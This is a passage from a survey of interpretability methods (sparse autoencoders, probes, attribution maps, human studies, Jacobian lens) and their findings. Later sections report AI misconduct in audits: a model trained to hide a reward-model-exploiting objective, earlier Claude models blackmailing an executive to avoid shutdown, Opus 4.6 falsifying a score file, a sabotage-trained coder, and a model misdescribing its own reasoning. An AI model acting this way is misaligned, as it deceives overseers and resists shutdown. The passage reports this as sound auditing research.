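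The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. These probes also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the reconstruction leaves out some information about harmful intent that choosing better features can't recover.

The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. This was significant because the team had released Gemma Scope, the SAEs that most of these comparisons use. The team's result isn't fully independent of the result on 113 datasets, since Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. Linear probes also don't always generalise this well, as the failure of the malicious-request probe in *False Sense of Security* showed.

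### Discovering concepts instead of acting on them

All these comparisons start from a concept that somebody has already named. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argue that this explains the negative results, because a method trained on examples of a concept should beat one trained without them. On this view, SAEs should be used to find concepts that nobody has thought to look for.

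Their main evidence is HypotheSAEs, a method from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), by largely the same group. It looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. It trains an SAE on embeddings of the texts, selects the features that best predict the outcome, and has a language model describe each one, for example as "mentions being surprised or shocked". Each description is a hypothesis that researchers can check on new texts. On real datasets, HypotheSAEs produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the methods it was compared with. It also used a tenth to a hundredth of the computation of recent methods that have language models propose hypotheses directly.

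These studies support using SAEs to explore data. They give weaker support for using SAEs to understand a network, because the discoveries are about headlines and political speeches, and the embeddings only serve to represent the text. A stricter test would be to use SAEs to find something unexpected in a model itself, as in audits of models with hidden goals.

Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to make two discoveries about their datasets. With one feature, they found that AI-written texts in a dataset ended with a full stop more often than human ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting punctuation. Another feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences and conflicted with many of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models cast doubt on about a quarter of those labels.

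The researchers later found that logistic regression could have led them to both problems. For the full-stop problem, they ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it responded most to punctuation. This weakens the claim that finding such problems requires an SAE. But a probe gives one direction that combines everything useful for the task, while an SAE gives several features that a researcher can inspect separately.

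### What labels cost and what they add

Labels used to be the main expense of supervised methods. In AxBench, each training example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so the 144 examples for a concept cost less than one cent. There is now little reason to avoid labels for any concept that a person can describe to a language model. To add a concept later, a supervised method trains one more direction, whereas an SAE that lacks the concept may need retraining. Working without labels is an advantage only when nobody can yet describe the concept or when the labels are wrong.

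Some sentences in the grammar dataset had doubtful labels. On these, the single SAE feature agreed with the language models' verdict more often than logistic regression did, although the two were about equally accurate overall. Logistic regression had learned some of the mistakes in its labels, while the SAE was trained without labels. However, the SAE's training objective can cause other errors. For example, a feature for words starting with "s" can fail to activate on "short", and a feature can miss a phrase in French.

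The two kinds of method can also be used in sequence: a researcher can use an SAE to notice an unexpected concept, generate labelled examples of it, and train a probe to detect it reliably. The Jacobian lens can replace the SAE in the first step, but only for concepts that are single tokens. Gradient-based attribution needs no labelled concepts when it explains an output the model already produces, but it returns scored pixels or tokens, so a person still has to work out what concept they share.

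## Studies of whether explanations help people

A correct explanation of a network can still be useless to the person reading it. Researchers usually measure usefulness by asking people to predict what a model will do. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. In both tasks, researchers compare people's accuracy with and without explanations.

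Flaws in a study's design can easily make explanations look helpful. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that an explanation can give the answer away if people see it for the same input whose output they have to predict. And if the model is usually right, people can predict its output just by working out the right answer themselves. Their forward test therefore used different inputs for explanation and testing, and the model was wrong on half of the test inputs.

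Thirty-two students made 2,166 predictions of two models' outputs. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. None of the five kinds of explanation used gradients. The closest to a gradient method was LIME, which alters an input many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 20, but by only 1 point on the reviews. Explanations that showed a similar training example raised accuracy by 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation, where students predicted the model's output for an altered input. These were the only two significant effects among 20 overlapping estimates, and chance alone would produce about one.

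The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Their ratings didn't predict whether they then answered correctly, so asking people whether they find an explanation convincing is a poor substitute for testing them.

### Saliency maps on three tasks

Colin, Fel and colleagues tested attribution maps on 1,150 online participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). Each participant completed three rounds. In each round, they studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new images without any explanation. While studying, some participants also saw attribution maps and others saw only the predictions. A control group saw maps of visually striking regions, which don't depend on the model.

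In the first task, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. The third used a standard photograph classifier that often confuses red foxes with kit foxes.

The utility score is the accuracy of people who studied with maps divided by the accuracy of people who studied without them. On huskies and wolves, people without maps averaged 61.6 percent and people with Grad-CAM maps averaged 82.5 percent. Grad-CAM's score was therefore 1.34. SmoothGrad and occlusion also helped significantly on this task. On the leaves, plain saliency maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave smaller but significant gains. No method helped with the foxes.

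Colin and colleagues also ran a pixel-deletion test on each method. Methods that did well on this test were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful. With only six methods and three tasks, this is weak evidence that usefulness falls as deletion scores rise, but it gives no support for using deletion scores to predict usefulness.

They suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model responds to the ear's width, its point or its colour. In support of this, the regions highlighted in the two classes looked most alike in the fox task, and across all the tasks the maps tended to have lower utility when these regions looked more alike.

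### Learned concepts on the same tasks

If that explanation is right, showing people what the model detects should help. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) tested this on the same three tasks. Its method cuts images into crops, records a layer's activations for each crop, and expresses those activations as sums of non-negative amounts of a few directions. It then shows people the crops that best match each direction, along with the direction's importance for the class. The full version adds a heatmap for each direction, computed with Grad-CAM. The comparison also included ACE, an older method that groups image segments with similar activations.

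| What people saw while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control maps that ignore the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
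| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The full version of CRAFT did best on the first two tasks, clearly on one and barely on the other, but it combines both families of methods. Concepts alone scored about the same as the best attribution maps. The attribution scores are the same as in the earlier study, so the two families were tested in different rounds of participants, and small differences between their scores mean little.

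The result for the foxes counts against the idea that people need to know "what" as well as "where". Concepts should have helped most on this task, yet all three concept methods scored below every attribution method. CRAFT's concepts may have been too coarse to capture the shape of an ear, or people may have needed something else.

People did find the concepts coherent. In a separate test, volunteers saw five crops from one class, four of them from the same concept, and had to pick the odd one out. Machine learning experts were right 70 percent of the time and other people 61 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The fox result suggests that coherent concepts aren't always enough to predict what a model will do.

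### Finding a spurious cue

A spurious cue, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether explanations would lead people to reject a model that relies on such a cue. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend each of a set of dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

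| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores for concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model, since a rating of 3 is neutral. The median ratings also allow a milder interpretation, because people with SmoothGrad maps rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, the same gap as for people with TCAV. The warned TCAV users rated both models lower. Still, a neutral rating wouldn't be enough to keep a hospital from using a faulty model.

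The study also compared explanations automatically, using images of dogs and X-rays of hands and knees. Attribution maps highlighted a visible tag when the model relied on it, but also to some extent when the model ignored it. TCAV gave fewer false alarms. Both kinds of method had trouble with a blurred background. A map also can't highlight a tag on an X-ray that has none, and TCAV tests only the concepts that someone thinks to supply. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about unknown cues, but its test compares explanations from spurious and normal models without involving people.

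Attribution maps did help people in the husky and wolf experiment, but those participants only had to predict the model's answers, and the background was visible in the images they studied. Deciding whether to recommend a model takes a further step, because someone can notice that a model relies on snow without concluding that it is unfit for use.

### Guessing what activates a unit

In studies of learned features, people usually predict how an internal part of the network will respond, rather than what the network will output. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people example images for one channel of GoogLeNet, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The examples were either synthetic images made by feature visualization or photographs that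 produced extreme activations in the channel.

In an experiment by Borowski and colleagues, ten people were 82 percent accurate with synthetic images and 92 percent accurate with photographs, where guessing would give 50 percent. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The researchers had included the photographs as a simple comparison method and were surprised that they worked better. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than anyone else. Using channels that earlier researchers had picked out as especially interpretable did not help much either.

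Photographs may have an advantage when the test images are photographs too. Synthetic images are supposed to isolate the cause of the response, and Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task where this should matter. They made two versions of a photograph by covering part of it with a square, placed to lower the channel's activation as much as possible in one version and as little as possible in the other. People had to choose the version that activated the channel more.

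The 323 online participants were about 67 percent accurate with synthetic images and 66 to 67 percent accurate with photographs or other kinds of examples. Without examples, they were 60 percent accurate, perhaps because they assumed that covering the main object matters most. Even on a task that should favour synthetic images, they helped no more than photographs did, and neither helped very much.

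*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the photograph-guessing task on nine image models, with 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. The models ranged in size from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) to 89 million, and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images. With photographs, participants were about 80 percent accurate for every model. Accuracy did not improve with larger models or larger training sets, and it was slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet. Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did for every model. Training a network to resist adversarial images made its synthetic images more helpful, but not as helpful as photographs.

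Even 80 percent accuracy overstates how well people understood the units, because the test photographs had the most extreme activations in the dataset. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs from around the 99th percentile, and was close to chance with synthetic examples. People had learned to recognise what activated a unit most strongly, but not its ordinary behaviour. Polysemantic neurons may explain part of this, since the study tested single units rather than directions. The largest model it tested is also tiny by current standards.

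### Language models as labellers and judges

Tests with people are too expensive for large networks. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, or $3.60 per unit, and an SAE can have millions of features. Researchers therefore now use language models to write labels and to check them.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023) set the pattern for automated labeling by using GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2. An "explainer" model reads texts along with a neuron's activations and writes a short label (Bau Lab, *Automated Interpretability*). A "simulator" model then does forward simulation in place of a person, using the label to predict the neuron's activations on other text. More accurate predictions give the label a higher score.

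The later pipeline of Paulo and colleagues gives the judge an easier task, called detection scoring, in which it reads the label and a passage and decides only whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), this change and the use of open models cut the cost by a factor of about 150. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the pipeline to label and score 540 features for about $50, including $45 for scoring. At that rate, about nine cents per feature, labeling and scoring an SAE with 16 million features would still cost nearly $1.5 million.

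### What a high score misses

A label can get a high score even if the feature misses many of the cases the label covers. Suppose a collection of 100,000 texts contains 100 harmful requests, and a feature labeled "harmful requests" is active on 60 of them and on nothing else. A typical test might use 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random texts that don't. The random texts have about a 2 percent chance of including any of the 40 missed requests, so the label will almost certainly get a perfect score even though the feature misses 40 percent of the harmful requests.

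*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets a stricter standard for labels, requiring the neuron to be active on all the texts its label covers and on no others. It also tests whether the neuron has the causal role the label implies. Even the labels GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and their neurons showed little of the implied causal effect.

When a neuron isn't active where its label implies it should be, the label is wrong, because the neuron is part of the model. When this happens with an SAE feature, the label may be wrong, or the feature may be a poor approximation of something in the model. Tian and colleagues therefore measured a feature's sensitivity without using labels, by checking how often it activated on imitations of the texts that activate it. When they added labels to the prompt for generating the imitations, the new texts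 activated the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

Average sensitivity was at least 0.85 even in the largest SAEs, so most features are fairly sensitive, but label scores are a poor guide to which ones aren't. Label scores and sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24, and 23 features with label scores of at least 0.9 were active on a fifth or fewer of the imitations. Label scores can also be too low, since many features with low scores and high sensitivity looked interpretable on inspection. The human check of the imitations covered only 102 texts, and at least one of the researchers was a rater, although the raters didn't know which texts were imitations.

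*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes structural shortcuts in public evaluation data that can inflate scores, so the judge may not even need the label. A simple check is to give the judge a wrong label, or none. If the judge relies on the label, the score should then fall to chance. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises a similar problem for studies in which language models replace people in predicting a model's output, since the language models can bypass the explanations. A capable language model may solve the task itself. Hase and Bansal included so many of their models' mistakes because of this same problem.

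### Recent studies with people and missing comparisons

Some recent studies do involve people. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each participant spent 30 minutes of a two-hour video call using SAE features to explore a classifier of news articles. The researchers suggested questions such as which features go with the label "Sports" and which go with mistakes. Because every participant had the features, the study can show how people use them but not whether they help people understand a model better. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) checked whether automatic measures, such as how clear a feature's theme is, agree with human judgement.

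None of these experiments compares the two families on a language model, for example by asking one group to predict the model's output from token attributions and another to predict it from SAE features. CRAFT's comparison comes closest, but it used image classifiers and a simpler way of finding concepts than an SAE. The comparison of SmoothGrad with TCAV also used images, and TCAV depends on concepts that people choose in advance. The unit-guessing results can't substitute for such a comparison, because someone could predict every channel's response correctly and still not know how the classifier combines those responses into an answer.

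## Findings from real models

Researchers build interpretability methods to learn new things about a model, and both families have produced such findings. How far a finding can be trusted depends on how the researchers checked it, because a striking heatmap or feature label can be wrong in all the ways the controlled tests exposed.

### Tags on horse photographs and X-rays

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, reports the best-known finding from attribution. (Clever Hans was a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.) Lapuschkin's team examined an image classifier that recognised horses about as well as a deep neural network did. Heatmaps from relevance propagation often highlighted the bottom left corner of the photograph instead of the horse. About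 a fifth of the horse photographs had a photographer's tag in that corner, and the classifier had learned to use the tag to identify horses.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car "horse". The edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps, because Adebayo and colleagues found that maps can highlight a tag to some extent even when the model does not use it. Ordinary accuracy tests had not revealed the problem because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags.

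This classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes an image by statistics of its small patches, rather than a neural network. The researchers adapted relevance propagation to it. On the same photographs, the heatmaps for a deep network highlighted the horse and its rider.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to group the heatmaps for each class by similarity, so that a researcher could look for odd ones by checking a few from each group instead of thousands. For horses, one group of heatmaps highlighted horses with riders, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

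Neural networks also learn shortcuts like this. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34 percent of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent from the other. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third. A classifier that ranked every X-ray from the first system above every X-ray from the second, without looking for pneumonia, would have scored about 0.86 on the two-system test.

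The researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital system, and it was right more than 99.9 percent of the time. They examined it with class activation mapping, the method that Grad-CAM generalises. Some of the heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side.

To check whether a pneumonia detector would exploit such clues, Zech and colleagues selected training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital system. With equal rates, the detector did about as well on the third system as on the first two. With a tenfold difference, its score improved on the first two systems but not on the third. This result supports the claim that the detector used the hospital as a clue. It doesn't show that the detector recognised the hospital by the token, because the heatmaps of the token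 came from the other network and nobody tested the detector with the tokens removed.

### What attribution graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A heatmap can locate a tag but can't show the intermediate steps of a calculation. Attribution graphs are meant to show these steps by tracing the connections between transcoder features on one prompt. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

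When the model writes a rhyming couplet, it can choose the last word of a line before writing the rest. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model finished the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The researchers had expected the model to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

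Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but didn't rhyme. In both cases the earlier words of the line changed to suit the new ending, which is hard to explain if the model picks its last word only when it gets there.

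Work with the Jacobian lens, a different method, supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the planned rhyme appears in the lens at the start of the line, and that swapping it for another word changes the whole line. Anthropic obtained both results on its own models. Nanda could not reproduce the lens results on poetry in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

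The graphs also showed intermediate steps in other tasks:

- Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before it answered "Austin". Replacing these features with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".
- To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of features to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school.
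- Features for declining to answer were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. When the researchers activated the "familiar" features for an invented person, the model made up facts about him.

The addition result may explain why every method in the benchmark failed to find a carry in Gemma 2. If Gemma adds similarly to Claude 3.5 Haiku, there may be no carry to find. The result is also a reason not to rely on a model's explanation of itself, because Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the one sounds right but doesn't match what the researchers found inside the model.

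Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter. Even for these prompts, a graph explains only part of what happened, because transcoders reproduce the model's computation imperfectly and the method holds attention fixed. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took a person hours.

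### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In the Haiku study, the researchers chose which behaviours to investigate, but an auditor who suspects that something is wrong with a model usually doesn't know what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by planting a flaw in a model and giving the auditors no information about the flaw or how it got there. Because the researchers knew what the flaw was, the exercise is partly a test with a known answer.

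The flaw concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and not to reveal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases it had seen only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, not just a set of separate behaviors.

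Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, failed. Between them, the successful teams used SAEs, prompts designed to expose the problem, and searches of the training data.

SAEs were useful mainly for deciding where to look. A feature that activated most strongly on texts about biases in reward models would seem odd in a general-purpose assistant, and an auditor could then look up the training documents that activated it. Those documents described the biases explicitly, so a text search of the training data could also find them. The exercise therefore shows that SAEs can help an audit, but it doesn't show that they were necessary for this one. It also can't show how much access to the weights and access to the training data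 each helped, because the same team lacked both.

Researchers who already knew the flaw later examined models of this kind with other methods. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for reward-model biases were active whenever their model spoke as the assistant, even on unrelated subjects. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to appease reward models.

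### The Jacobian lens in alignment audits

Anthropic also used the Jacobian lens on models without a planted flaw. One audit examined a scenario in which earlier Claude models had attempted blackmail. The model works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmails the executive.

The lens suggested one reason, because "fake" and "fictional" ranked high before the model had written anything, although the prompt presents the scenario as real. The words "leverage" and "blackmail" appeared at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. When Anthropic switched off the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" and ran the model again, the model now sometimes threatened blackmail.

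This intervention is the most important check in the audits. It suggests that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it represented the situation as a test, so good results on such tests may not carry over to situations that the model represents as real. Another possible explanation is that removing several directions damages the model, since removing all the strongest lens directions reduces multi-step reasoning to almost nothing. But a threat of blackmail takes some reasoning to produce, so general damage is a less likely explanation.

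In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, auditors asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file of scores instead of the system. The lens showed "realistic" while the model decided on the edit and "manipulation" while it typed the false numbers. Anthropic takes "realistic" as a likely sign that the model meant the false data to look plausible. The auditors could confirm the false numbers by reading the file. The lens adds evidence about intent, but Anthropic's interpretation of "realistic" rests on one word that could have other explanations.

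Researchers trained one model to write sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of this model's answer, even where the code looked unremarkable. It showed no such words for an unmodified model on the same request, so the lens does not produce them for every coding request. However, an auditor of a new model may have no unmodified version to compare it with. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found the same unrelated tokens in many layers when they used the lens on altered models.

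### Successes without a count of failures

All of these cases show that a method can find something, but not how often it misses. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models have a hidden goal, and a method finds it in 3 of them with no false alarms. Of the 97 models that pass, 7 still have one, so passing only lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 10 percent to about 7 percent. If the method had found 9 of the 10, passing would lower the chance to about 1 percent, but a published account of one success is compatible with either detection rate.

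Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda on the same asymmetry. Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". One well-checked case is enough to show that a model has a problem, but reassuring the public about a model requires knowing how often interpretability methods miss problems.

The opposite danger is reporting false findings, which researchers can avoid only by checking. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested so many points in the brain that some passed by chance. A researcher who searches thousands of SAE features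 or a long list of tokens for something suspicious runs a similar risk. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

The edited horse photographs and the rhyme interventions meet the second part of this standard, since each could have contradicted the explanation being tested. Success rates are much scarcer. One example is that attribution graphs gave insight on a quarter of prompts, although the researchers themselves judged what counted as insight. The hidden-objective exercise had four teams but only one model, so it provides hardly any evidence of how often audits would find other flaws.

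### The cat-and-car neuron

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence behind the claim that neurons are hopelessly mixed up. He had helped collect that evidence at OpenAI from the image classifier InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet.

The most famous example was a neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape they share. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, reports that pointed fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat also activate the neuron, while round things such as balls and wheels reduce its activation. Older feature visualizations had hidden the V shape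 because ImageNet contains so many animals that gradient ascent drifted towards whiskers and fur.

The fireboat is a counterexample, like the spoon that activated the "dog fur" neuron. It fits the new interpretation and neither part of the old one. But almost any set of photographs has some shape in common, and a researcher looking for one will tend to find it. A stricter check would be to give people only the label "V shape" and have them predict how strongly new photographs activate the neuron.

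Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced superposition, the idea that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons. In that circuit, a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons, which Cammarata and Chris Olah interpreted as the network storing "car" there for later layers to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons respond to things that face the camera and look symmetrical, including both cars and dogs.

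### InceptionV1 retrained

Some neurons in the late layers of InceptionV1 were hard to interpret, and Cammarata attributes this to the architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer made sense. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes that later researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Retraining the original design still produced late layers that were hard to interpret, so the design changes seem to have made the difference.

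If superposition were the cause, shrinking the network should make its neurons more mixed, because the same features would have to share fewer neurons. Cammarata trained versions of the network ranging 300-fold in size and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts instead. One neuron would respond to all cars, where a larger network had several for different kinds. Leiphone describes an extreme case in which Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10. All ten remained interpretable, and one combined ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

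This is the opposite of what happened in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which packed five features into two neurons once the features became rare enough. The toy features were independent of one another, so there were no related ones to group. Curves at neighbouring angles are related, and a network loses less by merging them than by merging a curve with an unrelated feature. Both results can therefore be right, and it is still unclear which situation is more common in large models.

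Experiments with people fit the architectural explanation less well. In a study by Zimmermann and colleagues, people guessed which photographs activate a unit slightly less accurately for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet. The study sampled units from the whole network and gave people only example images, whereas Cammarata concentrated on late layers and had better tools. Still, a network that an expert with good tools can broadly read may be no easier for other people to understand.

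### Neurons in language models

In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", since the neuron can do different things depending on the sign. From preliminary audits, he estimates that about 90 percent of the poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7 percent have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

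The 90 percent figure depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as a single job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations that seemed unrelated predicted that the next word was "boat", but the tool did not detect this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata warns against treating the number as precise and considers it more important to understand why things share a neuron.

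His explanation, which he calls recursive generalization, is that a neuron learns to detect new patterns during training by building on those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would call the neuron polysemantic.

If he is right, one of the main arguments for SAEs becomes much weaker. Researchers train SAEs because they believe the network's own units are arbitrary mixtures that only a second network can separate. As a result, they accept reconstruction error, absorption, and features that change with the SAE's seed and size. Neurons have none of these problems because they are parts of the model. Leiphone adds that, by Cammarata's measurements, SAE features respond to a wider range of things than neurons do, which would mean the SAE had increased the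 mixing it was meant to undo.

Earlier results support the same conclusion. On the benchmark where researchers looked for a known variable, SAE features did no better than plain neurons, and many transcoder features closely match single neurons. As a counterexample, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that SAEs could split some of that model's polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings. Cammarata could answer that a neuron with several related offshoots can also be split, so splitting doesn't show that the parts were unrelated.

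The argument also applies only to neurons in MLPs. A researcher who wants to know what the residual stream holds still has to find directions, with an SAE, a probe or the Jacobian lens.

### Objections and later evidence

*Media Monitor* reports that the essay drew enthusiastic reactions online and sharp criticism from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings, and that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the news wasn't a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much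 combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent are compatible because they measure different things. In the two-neuron network, a researcher could label *h*₁ and *h*₂ perfectly and still not be able to predict the score without knowing that *s* = 3*h*₁ + 4*h*₂. A large model has millions of neurons and many more connections, so researchers could have clear labels for most of its neurons and still understand almost none of its computation.

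Potts's objection is weaker now than it was in October. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported Goodfire's measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called "experts". Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The judge was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.

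Random text is an easy alternative, because it seldom contains the near misses that would show that a label is too broad. In a second, more demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and replaced it with activations that a model had simulated from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

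The sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended it to 23 open models, measuring how many neurons had to stay on for each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In dense models, which have no experts, larger members of a family needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number of neurons needed rose with model size in every family.

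| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

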